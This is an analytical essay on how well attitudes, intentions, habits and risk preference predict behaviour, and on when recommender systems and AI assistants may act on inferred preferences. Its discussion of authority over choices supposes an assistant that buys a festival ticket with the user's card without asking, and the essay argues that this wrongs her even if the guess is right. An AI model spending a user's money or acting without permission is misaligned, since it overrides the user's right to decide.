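*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together six meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The studies measured people's attitudes or intentions first and their behaviour later. An intention here is a decision to do something, such as exercising five times a week. The fourth column below translates each correlation into the chance that someone in the top half for attitude or intention is also in the top half for the behaviour, assuming both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated,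 the chance would be 50 per cent.

| | Correlation with later behaviour | Variance explained | Chance of being in the top half for both | Correlation after allowing for past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude (426 studies) | .30 | 9% | 60% | .14 |
| Intention (465 studies) | .42 | 18% | 64% | .22 |

An earlier average for intentions, which McDermott (2016) takes from a 2002 review, was higher, at .53 or 28 per cent of the variance.

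The last column, based on 239 of the studies, matters most to a company that already has records of what people do. Someone who has run every week for years probably likes running and will probably run next month, but knowing her attitude may add little to a prediction based on her record. Conner and Norman describe the .22 for intentions as a medium to large effect, which is generous, since it would fall between small and medium on the scale they use for ordinary correlations. But they also point out that researchers often measure past and future behaviour with the same questions, which may exaggerate the link between the two and understate how much attitudes add.

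Attitudes seem to affect behaviour mainly through intentions. When researchers control for intentions, the correlation between attitude and behaviour drops from .30 to .12. Whether people do an activity correlates .30 with how pleasant they find it, but only .19 with how beneficial they think it is. Most of this research concerns health, but if the same is true of music, a service would learn more by asking our listener whether she enjoys jazz than by asking whether she thinks jazz is worth knowing.

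These averages also hide large differences. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated .60 with behaviour among people whose intentions had stayed stable and .27 among those whose intentions had shifted, so they explained 36 per cent of the variance in the first group and 7 per cent in the second. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when they conflict with a person's other goals, or when she lives in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same plan is harder to carry out with less time and money.

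### What happens when intentions change

Changing something that predicts behaviour may not change the behaviour. The number of jazz records on someone's shelf may predict how much jazz she plays, but sending her more might make no difference. To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers have to change the intentions of a randomly chosen group and see what its members do.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. The average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison groups, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent of them.

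Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. According to Conner and Norman, the same review included 15 experiments that changed intentions by only 0.07, yet behaviour in those still rose by 0.20. The treatments must sometimes have worked in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. In a separate set of 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

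In 87 interventions that improved people's attitudes, attitudes rose by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38. Changing attitudes therefore seems to work better than changing intentions, but the two sets of results come from different experiments on different behaviours, so we can't conclude that a persuader should aim at attitudes and ignore intentions. The correlations don't answer the question either, because, as *The Intention-Behavior Gap* explains, how well something predicts behaviour doesn't indicate how much behaviour will change when somebody alters it.

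### Past behaviour and habit

Past behaviour is often the best predictor of future behaviour. *Laying the Foundation for Pregnancy Physical Activity Profiling* summarises two meta-analyses of studies based on a standard theory of attitudes and intentions. In one, people who were one standard deviation above average in past behaviour tended to be 0.55 standard deviations above average in later behaviour. In the other, which covered health behaviours such as diet and exercise, adding past behaviour explained a further 10.9 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and no other predictor was stronger.

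A liking, a habit or a lack of alternatives could all produce the same record of past behaviour, so the record doesn't explain the behaviour. Researchers measure habit separately by asking people how automatic an action has become. *Predicting active school travel* used objective measurements of how 126 pupils travelled. The pupils' intentions and sense of control explained 10 per cent of the variance in their journeys, and habit explained another 6 per cent. Only the habit of going by car or bus improved the prediction; a habit of walking did not. *Predicting fruit consumption* also found that habit and previous consumption each improved the predictions.

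According to Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, someone repeats an action automatically if she has practised it well and the setting stays the same. How often she has done it then directly predicts how often she will do it again. If the action is new to her, or the setting is unstable or difficult, she has to decide, and her past matters mainly because it helps shape what she intends. So last month's plays should predict very well what the listener puts on in her own kitchen, and less well what she chooses for her first long train journey.

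### Risk preference

Economists treat *risk preference*, a person's appetite for uncertain outcomes, as a basic fact about her that is supposed to help explain whether she buys insurance, which investments she picks and what job she takes. Financial companies assess it before selling certain products. It is also a good case for comparing stated and revealed preferences, because both can be measured in well-established ways. A psychologist may ask people how willing they are to take risks. Many economists object that nothing is at stake in the answers, and prefer to watch people choose between gambles for real money.

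*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) used both methods on 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Each person spent a day completing 39 measures, including questionnaires, choice tasks such as lotteries and pumping up a simulated balloon, and reports of risky activities such as smoking, drug use and gambling. Six months later, 109 of them repeated all the measures.

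| Average correlation | Questionnaires | Choice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With the same measure six months later | .68 | .46 |
| With other measures of the same type | .20 | .08 |
| With reports of actual risky activities | .13 | .03 |

The choice tasks did worse than the questionnaires on every measure. When people were ranked from most to least daring on each task, their average ranks looked almost as they would if the rankings had been random. Someone who gambled boldly on lotteries was hardly more likely than anyone else to take risks in the balloon-pumping task. The choice tasks were also noisier, but correcting for noise did not close the gap.

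*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on a far larger scale, using 358 measures of risk preference and data from 579,114 people. Its estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, were .61 for questionnaires about willingness to take risks, .60 for reports of risky activities and .25 for choice tasks. The average correlation between any two measures was just .17.

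The questionnaires' advantage in predicting real life is smaller than it looks. A correlation of .13 explains less than 2 per cent of the variance. People also reported their own risky activities, so anyone who likes to seem daring could have exaggerated both there and in the questionnaires. But the .13 is an average over many pairs of measures, including some we wouldn't expect to match closely, such as a question about investing and a report of smoking.

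More specific questions may predict behaviour better. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) surveyed 760 people about 19 kinds of risky behaviour in their own lives. General risk preference predicted risk-taking when it was the only predictor, but it stopped being useful once the analysis included impulsivity, thrill-seeking and attitudes to particular kinds of risk. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, followed by thrill-seeking and willingness to take risks with one's health. This too was a survey at a single time, so it can't show whether the predictors or the risk-taking came first. But it is evidence against treating "risk preference" as one quantity that a company can measure once and use everywhere.

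These results don't show that ratings are better evidence than a listening history. The choice tasks were brief and unfamiliar, and people may have improvised a strategy for each one, whereas a listening history records what someone did in her own life. A history is more like the reports of risky activities, which Bagaïni and colleagues found were about as reliable as the questionnaires on average. The reliability of those reports ranged from .91 for smoking to .18 for ethical risks such as cheating, and the reliability of listening histories may vary as much from one kind of music to another.

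### Does anyone have a risk attitude?

Chater, Johansson and Hall (2011), in *The Non-Existence of Risk Attitude*, conclude that psychologists should explain risky choices without appealing to risk attitudes. They cite experiments in which people's choices were almost unrelated when the same risk appeared as a gamble, an investment or an insurance problem. In other experiments, people picked a low-to-middle option from a range of safe bets, then did the same with a range of much riskier ones. Someone with a stable attitude to risk should have chosen from the top of the first range or the bottom of the second.

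On one account, people mostly copy others and their own past choices. A woman eats unpasteurised cheese because her neighbours eat it and because she ate it last year, and she may then explain her choices to herself in a way that makes her repeat them. If so, people will be consistent only between choices that look alike. We can expect her to treat one soft cheese much like another, but we shouldn't be able to predict from her cheese-eating whether she buys lottery tickets.

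The disagreement between choice tasks fits this theory well. But Frey and colleagues also found a general tendency across the questionnaires and the reports of real activities, and people's scores on it correlated .85 over six months. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people are consistent only between choices that look alike. Chater and colleagues could reply that someone who is asked whether she takes risks remembers what she has done, so her answer is stable because it draws on the same past. Frey and colleagues also suspect that people answer from memory. If so, the questionnaires work partly because they summarise past behaviour.

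Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that choices may also be inconsistent because people apply the same simple strategies in different environments and get different results. Kusev, van Schaik and Juliusson (2012) summarise this argument in *Human Preferences and Risky Choices*, which appeared in the same collection as the article. And if a preference is only a disposition, as Guala holds, copying could help produce it. The dispute matters more for predicting what people will do when their neighbours change than for predicting next week's choices.

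### Predicting without a psychological concept

A machine-learning model can predict choices without any of these concepts. Researchers can train a neural network on thousands of gambles and the choices people made. They can also give the network a psychological theory's predictions as an extra input, then test whether this improves its predictions on new data.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to psychology as a whole. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of data from psychological experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts what a participant will do next in an experiment described in words. They present it as a candidate for a unified theory of how people think.

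Even Centaur's critics accept that it predicts behaviour well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes Centaur's results on the "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests devised by its own makers, as remarkably good. The critics dispute what the results mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. The critics add that it could probably learn any data with enough regularity, including behaviour that no human could produce. For example, if researchers trained it on records of people who memorised ten thousand digits at a glance, it would presumably learn to predict that too.

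This hardly matters for predicting what the next participant will do, but it matters a good deal for predicting what participants would do in an experiment unlike those in the training data. A theory of memory rules out the ten-thousand-digit result before anyone runs the experiment. We have less reason to trust a model in new conditions if it would have fitted either result, though it may still turn out to be right.

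### Imitating one person

Developers can also try to make a language model simulate a particular person. They might give it an interview with her, or her answers to earlier questions, and ask it to answer new ones as she would. A model that predicts a group's total accurately may still predict its individual members badly. Of the 100 listeners in the earlier example, 70 put on dance music. Suppose that 70 of their 100 simulated counterparts also choose dance, but that the simulations match their own listeners no better than chance. The total is exactly right, but we should expect a simulation to agree with its own listener only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Guessing "dance" for everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time.

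Judging the simulation of an individual is harder still because people aren't perfectly consistent. It would be unfair to expect a model to predict a listener's answers better than she can repeat them, so developers may divide the model's score by her consistency. With the consistency figures from Frey and colleagues, a simulation that correlated .40 with people's later answers would score 59 per cent on the questionnaires (.40/.68) and 87 per cent on the choice tasks (.40/.46). The simulation is equally accurate in both cases, explaining 16 per cent of the variance, and scores higher on the choice tasks only because people are less consistent on them.

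A convincing test would therefore include the raw correlation too. It would also measure how much the interview improves predictions based on a few facts, such as the person's age and sex, since a model could do fairly well by relying on stereotypes.

### When the menu changes

Suppose a music app always shows School Disco above Late Jazz, and the listener picks School Disco on 80 per cent of evenings. The choice formula that reward models use gives School Disco a lead of about 1.39 points. That lead could come from the music, the position on the screen, or both. These explanations predict different results if a redesign puts Late Jazz on top.

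| Source of the lead | From the music | From the top position | Picks School Disco now | Picks School Disco after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The music | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Both equally | 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| The position | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |

A model trained on the old screen could predict the listener's choices correctly for years and then fail as soon as the screen changed. More evenings with the same layout would not show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict those evenings equally well. Swapping the two playlists on a few evenings would soon distinguish the explanations. The random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations has the same advantage.

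The concept of a preference is useful here because it helps designers identify the part of a user's choice that stays the same when only the layout changes. A neural network trained on enough different layouts could learn this without the concept. But no company can try every change in advance. To predict a choice that nobody has yet faced, such as buying a car under a new tax, we need an assumption about what will carry over from past choices.

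Which concept still predicts behaviour after a change depends on what changed. If School Disco disappears from the catalogue, the listener's goal of having something lively to cook to suggests what she will play instead. If a new record is added, her past choices between fast and slow tracks may help predict how she will respond to it. If the company moves the button she presses every evening without looking, the theory of Ouellette and Wood implies that her past plays will predict her behaviour less well and her intentions will predict it better, at least until she forms a new habit.

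Calling an estimate a preference doesn't guarantee that it will predict behaviour in other settings, however. In theory, someone's risk preference in one set of lotteries should predict how she plays other games for money, but in the Basel and Berlin study, the average correlation between such tasks was .08. A designer who estimates a preference on one screen has to check it on another before relying on it.

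### Matching the predictor to the purpose

To predict what people will play tomorrow on an app that hasn't changed, a company should start with what they played recently, and add other data only if it improves predictions on new data. Past behaviour helps much less with something a person has never done, such as going to a jazz concert. It makes more sense to ask whether she intends to go, preferably shortly before the date, so that her plans have less time to change. An insurer that wants to know whether someone smokes should ask about taking health risks, or about smoking itself, before asking about risk-taking in general.

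Someone who wants to change behaviour needs experiments, because the best predictor may be something nobody can alter, such as the past. A researcher who wants to explain behaviour may reasonably choose a theory that predicts slightly less well than Centaur if it identifies what would have to change for people to act differently.

Before a redesign, a company can combine these approaches. It could predict listeners' reactions from what it believes about their goals and habits, then show the new screen to a small random group and compare the predictions with what those people do. If the old model is wrong and the predictions based on goals are right, the company has a good reason to use goals for that kind of change, though not yet for others.

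## Does an inferred preference give a system a reason to act?

Knowing what a user prefers doesn't by itself give a system a reason to help her. Suppose a music service correctly infers that our listener prefers jazz to dance tracks. It seems obvious that the service should play her jazz, but a ticket agency could make the same inference and use it to charge her more for a jazz concert. Something else has to connect what she prefers with what a system ought to do.

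### The missing premise

Designers of recommender systems seldom explain why an inferred preference would give a system a reason to act. They usually describe a recommender as estimating what users prefer and using the estimates to find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this description contains a moral justification, since it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, recommender researchers have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and rely on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

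The usual reasoning has two steps: a user chose something, so she prefers it, and she prefers it, so it is better for her. In Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, economists argue that platforms implicitly assume both when they measure success by engagement. The first step is unreliable because habits and badly placed playlists also affect what people choose. The second could fail even if a company knew every user's preferences perfectly. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, but Not by (Only) Maximizing Accuracy*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) similarly object that machine learning researchers pursue accurate predictions by default, although nobody has shown why this should improve people's lives.

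In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They started from four influential papers on alignment, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with values. Two people read each one.

| What the papers did | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|
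| Neither defined nor described values | 79% |
| Treated preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Based values on principles | 9% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% |
| Did not say whose values they meant | 91% |

The review may overstate how much the field relies on preferences, because its four starting papers include some of the best-known work on training AI with human preferences, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. Some of its figures are also more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report that readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average, but their figures for the individual questions average only about 70 per cent. Readers agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75 per cent on whether it defined values, which is not much better than chance when most papers get the same answer.

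### Is welfare just getting what one prefers?

The simplest way to supply the missing premise is to hold that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, so that x is better for a person than y exactly when she prefers x to y. This view is attractive because it allows for different things suiting different people, and a company that accepts it doesn't have to decide whether jazz is more worthwhile than disco. If it is true, a correct inference about what someone prefers is also a correct inference about what is good for her.

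Misinformed preferences are a problem for this theory. Suppose the listener prefers one festival to another because she thinks a certain pianist will be there, but the pianist has cancelled. An assistant that gets her a ticket to the first festival has satisfied her preference, yet she may have a worse weekend than she would have had at the second. A defender of the theory can reply that only informed preferences count. That answers the example, but it means that her actual preference, however accurately a system infers it, matters only when it matches the one she would have if she knew the facts.

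Better information doesn't help when someone's preferences have adapted to poor options. Suppose a woman is turned down for every management job she applies for, and after some years she comes to prefer clerical work and stops looking at anything else. A job site correctly infers this and shows her only clerical jobs. She may not be wrong about any fact, including her chances of getting a management job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available. It points out that these changes differ from learning, because the new preferences aren't better informed or more rational than the old ones.

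Adapting isn't always bad. Someone who moves inland and comes to prefer hill walks to swimming has adapted, and we wouldn't want a travel app to keep suggesting the sea for her own good. To explain why the job-seeker's case is worse, we could require that people form their preferences under fair conditions. But we couldn't call conditions fair just because people prefer them, since people who have adapted to unfair conditions may prefer those. We would need some other reason for calling them fair, and the theory can't supply one from preferences alone.

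As Kanwal and Tran point out, a standard based on expressed preferences also can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson hold that preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person. They are good evidence when she is well informed and choosing for her own benefit. The preference for the festival was poor evidence because it rested on a factual mistake, and Erna's preference for no apple was poor evidence because she was being polite.

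This view explains why equally accurate inferences can justify more in one setting than in another. Suppose that when someone is informed and choosing for herself, the option she prefers is really better for her 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it is better only half the time. Suppose also that these conditions hold for 90 per cent of choices between films but only 30 per cent of choices between loans. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that the preferred option is the better one is then

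films: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

loans: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

A system that knew people's preferences with certainty would still misjudge what was good for them in 14 per cent of film choices and 38 per cent of loan choices, and a bad loan does far more damage than a bad film. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) concludes from such doubts that when a suggestion may well leave the user worse off, a recommender should either let her choose unaided or suggest something less likely to go wrong.

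If preferences are evidence of welfare, welfare must be something other than preferences, and philosophers disagree about what it is. We can still use evidence of welfare without settling that disagreement. People used thermometers long before physicists agreed on what heat was, and a company can be confident that unaffordable debt is bad for its customers without a theory of welfare. The disagreement matters more when plausible signs of welfare conflict. The listener might get less pleasure from jazz evenings than from dance evenings but find the jazz evenings more worthwhile. Her preference for jazz would then be evidence that she is better off with it only if welfare includes more than pleasure.

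### The case for recommenders

The evidential view also gives recommenders a better defence than the claim that preference and welfare are the same. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, agree with Khosrowi and Beck that recommender designers have taken their methods from mainstream welfare economics, but are much less troubled by it. A large platform offers far more than anyone could look through, so something has to narrow the options. Any way of narrowing them will affect what people pick, so recommenders' influence on choices isn't in itself an objection to them.

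Milano and colleagues accept that recommenders will pick up mistaken or "dirty" preferences, as the smart pantry did with Doritos. Purifying them would require seeing how people choose when the options are presented differently, and knowing what they understand about those options. Recommenders rarely have this information. Milano and colleagues therefore propose that companies monitor what their systems infer, audit how they present options, and explain recommendations so that people can use them for their own ends.

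This defence requires only that inferred preferences are usually better evidence than nothing, and the extra searches customers made in the Alibaba experiment support that. But overload justifies having a recommender without justifying any particular goal for it. Ranking films by whether viewers were glad to have watched them would shorten the list just as well as ranking them by clicks.

Milano and colleagues also want designers to openly consider the interests of item providers, the platform and society, as well as those of users. A shopper may prefer a product made of single-use plastic, and recommending it may be best for her, but if a million shoppers get the same recommendation, the waste affects everyone. This problem would remain even if each user's preferences perfectly matched their welfare.

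Some economists have revised the theory of welfare that recommender designers borrowed. *Beyond Revealed Preference* proposes to rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the listener sometimes picks jazz over dance and sometimes the reverse, but never picks a playlist with adverts when the same one is available without them. The version without adverts then ranks higher, while jazz and dance remain unranked. Under weak assumptions, such rankings are never circular, even when the person's choices are inconsistent.

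This rule never overrules what people choose, so a company could hardly use it to impose its own ideas on them. For the same reason, it can't correct a mistake that someone makes every time. If a mislabelled snack contains nuts and a person with an allergy always picks it, the rule ranks it above the safe one. It also can't settle whether the music service should play jazz or dance music, which is the decision the service has to make.

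### Authority over one's own choices

A parent may use a music service to play nursery rhymes all afternoon for her toddler. She isn't choosing for her own benefit, so her preference is poor evidence of what is good for her. The service surely still has a reason to play what she wants, and a natural explanation is that the choice is hers to make. The same explanation applies to someone who knowingly spends an evening watching a terrible film.

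Having this authority is separate from exercising it well. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes autonomy as a set of capacities, such as acting on motives one recognises as one's own, from autonomy as a right to make choices about one's own life without arbitrary interference. Someone who believes a fake news story may fail to make an informed decision, but she still has the right to decide. A website can violate that right by trying to mislead people, even if they are too experienced to be fooled.

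If the right to choose is what matters, a system needs a person's agreement for some actions. A very accurate system might seem able to act without that agreement. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that the listener would agree to spend £60 on a festival ticket, and buys one with her card without asking her. She now has what she would have chosen.

She could still reasonably object. The fact that you would have lent your neighbour your car doesn't excuse him for taking it without asking. Correctly guessing that you would agree doesn't give him your permission. If he had asked, you could also have told him that you needed the car back by six, or refused for no good reason. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove the objection, just as we would still want to hold an election if a pollster could predict everybody's vote perfectly.

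On the other hand, people often act on such predictions without wronging anyone. A friend who gets to the café first may order your usual coffee. If she is wrong, little harm is done, and friends generally understand that they may do this for each other. The understanding is itself a kind of permission, and the prediction only helps her to use it well. Similarly, a listener who presses a button marked "surprise me" has asked the service to guess what she would like. She has not asked it to spend her money or tell her friends what it has guessed. (Doctors sometimes have to predict what an unconscious patient would agree to, but they do so because they can't ask.)

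A correct prediction that a user would agree can therefore guide a system that already has permission to choose, but it can't substitute for that permission. This objection applies much less to recommendations than to assistants that buy things or send messages, since users can ignore a recommendation.

People's authority over their choices also doesn't settle which of their preferences a system should follow when these conflict. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a lawyer who took up her career to please her parents and wishes she had become a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but on reflection she doesn't endorse that desire. A careers site that relied on her clicks might correctly infer that she is interested in legal jobs and send her more of them. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate people's reflective desires in this way because they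 rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves, much as a good friend's advice can. If the careers site explained that it was suggesting legal jobs because she had opened so many, she might ask herself why she kept opening them. For this to work, users must be able to see the reason for a recommendation and change what the system does. Otherwise, he warns, they may draw false conclusions about themselves from suggestions they can't interpret.

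### Keeping options open

All these approaches assume that there is a preference to satisfy, learn from or respect. Sugden doubts that people have a rational inner self with complete preferences, and has proposed judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people. On his *opportunity criterion*, it is good for someone to have a wider range of options, whether or not her preferences among them are coherent. One set of options gives her more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and more. If she picks a Mars bar when hungry and an apple when full, it is enough to make sure she can get both, without finding out whether she really prefers one of them.

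On this view, an inferred preference can be a reason to make some options easier to find, but never a reason to remove others. The music service could put dance tracks first as long as the listener could still find jazz easily. The criterion also works well for the job-seeker who has adapted to rejection. The site should let her see management jobs even if there is no doubt that she now prefers clerical ones, and nobody has to decide whether her preference is authentic.

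But a longer list isn't always worth more. By the strict definition, adding a million tracks of static to a catalogue gives listeners more opportunity, even though it makes anything they like harder to find. A recommender is useful because it shows people fewer things. To judge one sensibly, we would have to count only the options that a user can realistically find, understand and take up. *From Engagement to Empowerment* similarly argues that recommenders for matters such as jobs and education should draw on Sen and Nussbaum's *capability approach*, which judges people's situations by what they are actually able to do and be.

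Many sets of options also can't be compared by size. A home page with ten dance playlists and two jazz playlists has the same number as one with two dance and ten jazz, and neither page contains everything on the other. A designer with room for only twelve playlists has to choose between them, and the obvious way is to ask which options the listener has reason to value, which makes her preferences relevant again.

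People also sometimes want fewer options. The owner of the smart pantry would like it to stop ordering large bags of Doritos. A supporter of the opportunity criterion could say that being able to restrict oneself is a valuable opportunity, so the pantry should offer a setting that blocks those orders. This seems right, but the setting removes options the owner would otherwise have at eleven at night. Saying that he has more opportunity overall gives priority to what he wanted when he switched it on.

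### Standards that suit the job

A librarian who knows a reader's taste should use it to recommend books, and shouldn't report it to the reader's employer. Her job determines what she may do with what she knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for something similar in AI, in roughly these steps:

1. People form their preferences from values, social norms and reasons, so their preferences are signs of something more basic.
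2. Those preferences vary between settings and change over time, and people sometimes can't say which of two options is better. A system that helps someone with many things over many years will find several conflicting sets of preferences, with gaps in them.
3. Deciding which set to follow, or what to do about the gaps, takes a standard that the preferences themselves don't provide.
4. Developers already use such standards. When they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, they aren't asking what the raters would like for themselves.
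5. Developers should therefore aim openly for standards that suit each system's role.
6. Since AI systems also affect people who don't use them, and people's values differ, those affected should negotiate the standards together.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general-purpose AI assistant to the standard of a good assistant. It would stay uncertain about what the user wants and avoid assuming that her preferences in one area of life carry over to another. If she had to choose between options that are difficult to compare, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and would refuse to help her harm others. It would still have to learn what she prefers, but it would use that knowledge as a good assistant should.

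The strongest part of the argument is that a further standard is needed. If the listener's present tastes conflict with those she would have after a month of jazz, no amount of data on either will settle which an assistant should act on. The description of current practice is less convincing. It fits raters who work from written instructions, but developers also collect votes from ordinary users, who may just pick the answer they like.

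Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think a system can reasonably aim to satisfy preferences in limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. Choosing the next song is presumably another such task. Their proposal makes more difference to an assistant that advises someone on her work, money and friendships for years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up their argument and adds that training usually relies on raters' judgements as they were when collected, while users and the world keep changing.

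### Who should agree to the standards?

People other than users also have a stake in what a system does. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Even if those answers are accurate, they may not justify building the model, because the writers whose work it copies also have a claim. One solution would be to give copyright holders a veto.

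Acting on an inferred preference for music also affects musicians. Milano and colleagues describe how Spotify pooled subscribers' money and paid artists in proportion to their total number of plays. Suppose two subscribers pay £10 each and all the money goes to artists. One plays 10 jazz tracks and the other plays 990 dance tracks. The jazz musicians get 1 per cent of £20, or 20p, although one subscriber played only jazz. If the service wrongly treats a jazz fan as a dance fan, the jazz musicians lose money. Under this system, even a correct inference about heavy listeners can shift money away from them. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that the people a recommender affects, including those who make the content, should help to design it and not just take part in user studies.

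Such standards may still depend on preferences, since people will presumably agree to the standards they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that one could defend the copyright veto as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. Similarly, *Position* (2026) rejects aligning AI with the combined preferences of humanity, but defends its own minimum standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that appealing to preferences about which preferences to have doesn't help, because people disagree about those too, and someone has to specify any procedure for settling the disagreement.

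The reply is right that people's wants have to come in somewhere, but it matters whether they come in when people choose a standard or when an assistant applies it. Two football teams may adopt the offside rule because they want a fair game. During the match, each team wants every decision to go its way, and the referee rightly ignores this. Similarly, people could choose a standard for assistants partly because they prefer it, and the standard could still rule out acting on what a user wants at the moment.

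Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also require more of an agreement than people's acceptance. On the account they favour, developers should be able to justify a standard to each person affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The job-seeker, for example, may accept a poor standard because she expects little, but her acceptance wouldn't make it fair. This requirement depends on a view of what is reasonable, though, and people will disagree about that too.

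Where people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they *would* agree to. This replaces actual agreement with a prediction, much as the assistant did when it bought the festival ticket. The replacement is easiest to accept when it fills gaps in an agreement people have actually made, as courts do with incomplete contracts, and harder to accept when a company predicts what everyone would agree to and the prediction suits its product.

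Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to find it far easier to agree on norms for particular systems than on a single ranking of all outcomes. They do not test this, but it is plausible for simple cases. Listeners and musicians who disagree about what makes a life go well might still agree that a music service may use its guesses about people's tastes to choose the next track, but may not sell those guesses to a ticket agency to help it set prices.

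## When should a system act on a guess, and when should it ask?

Even if listeners, musicians and the company have agreed that an assistant may use its guesses about a person's taste to help her, the assistant still has to decide whether each guess is good enough to act on. Suppose our listener opens an email from a friend mentioning that a jazz trio is playing on Thursday. The assistant could book her a ticket, ask whether she wants one, or leave her alone.

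In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked on a smaller version of this problem with LookOut, a program that read people's emails as they opened them and guessed whether they would want to arrange a meeting. It had learned to estimate the probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz proposed that such a program should act only when it expects acting to be better for the user than doing nothing.

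### A threshold for acting

Say that a ticket the listener wants is worth 10 to her, a ticket she doesn't want costs her 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. (The numbers are invented, but the method is Horvitz's.) If p is the probability that she wants the ticket, then

value of booking = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

This is above zero only when p is above 2/3, so the assistant should book if it is more than two-thirds sure and otherwise do nothing.

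Now let the assistant ask her first. The question costs her 1 in time and annoyance, and the assistant then does what she says:

value of asking = 10p − 1.

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1. Booking without asking is better than asking only when 30p − 20 is more than 10p − 1, that is, when p is above 0.95. When p is 0.8, booking is worth 4 and asking is worth 7. The assistant's guess would probably have been right, but a question is a small inconvenience that avoids the one wrong booking in five that she would have had to pay for.

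Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, b the benefit of a wanted action, c the harm of an unwanted one, and q the burden of a question. In general, the assistant should ask when p is between q/b and 1 − q/c. If q/b is larger than 1 − q/c, it should never ask.

| | Wanted action | Unwanted action | Question | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket | 10 | −20 | −1 | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
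| A ticket she can easily cancel | 10 | −2 | −1 | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Ten times the stakes | 100 | −200 | −1 | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.995 | above 0.995 |
| The ticket, when she is busy | 10 | −20 | −4 | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| The next song | 2 | −1 | −1 | below 0.33 | never | above 0.33 |

An assistant can act on a much weaker guess if the user can easily cancel the action. When the stakes are high, it should almost always ask. A music service is right not to ask before each song, because skipping a bad song is no more trouble than answering a question.

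How much a mistake matters also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, and less annoying on a large screen. Failing to help someone in a hurry may also do harm. Suppose the concert will sell out, so the listener loses 5 if she wanted a ticket and the assistant did nothing. If the assistant can't ask, the threshold for booking then falls from 67 to 57 per cent.

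A program can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by doing less. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant could similarly reserve a ticket for 24 hours without paying for it.

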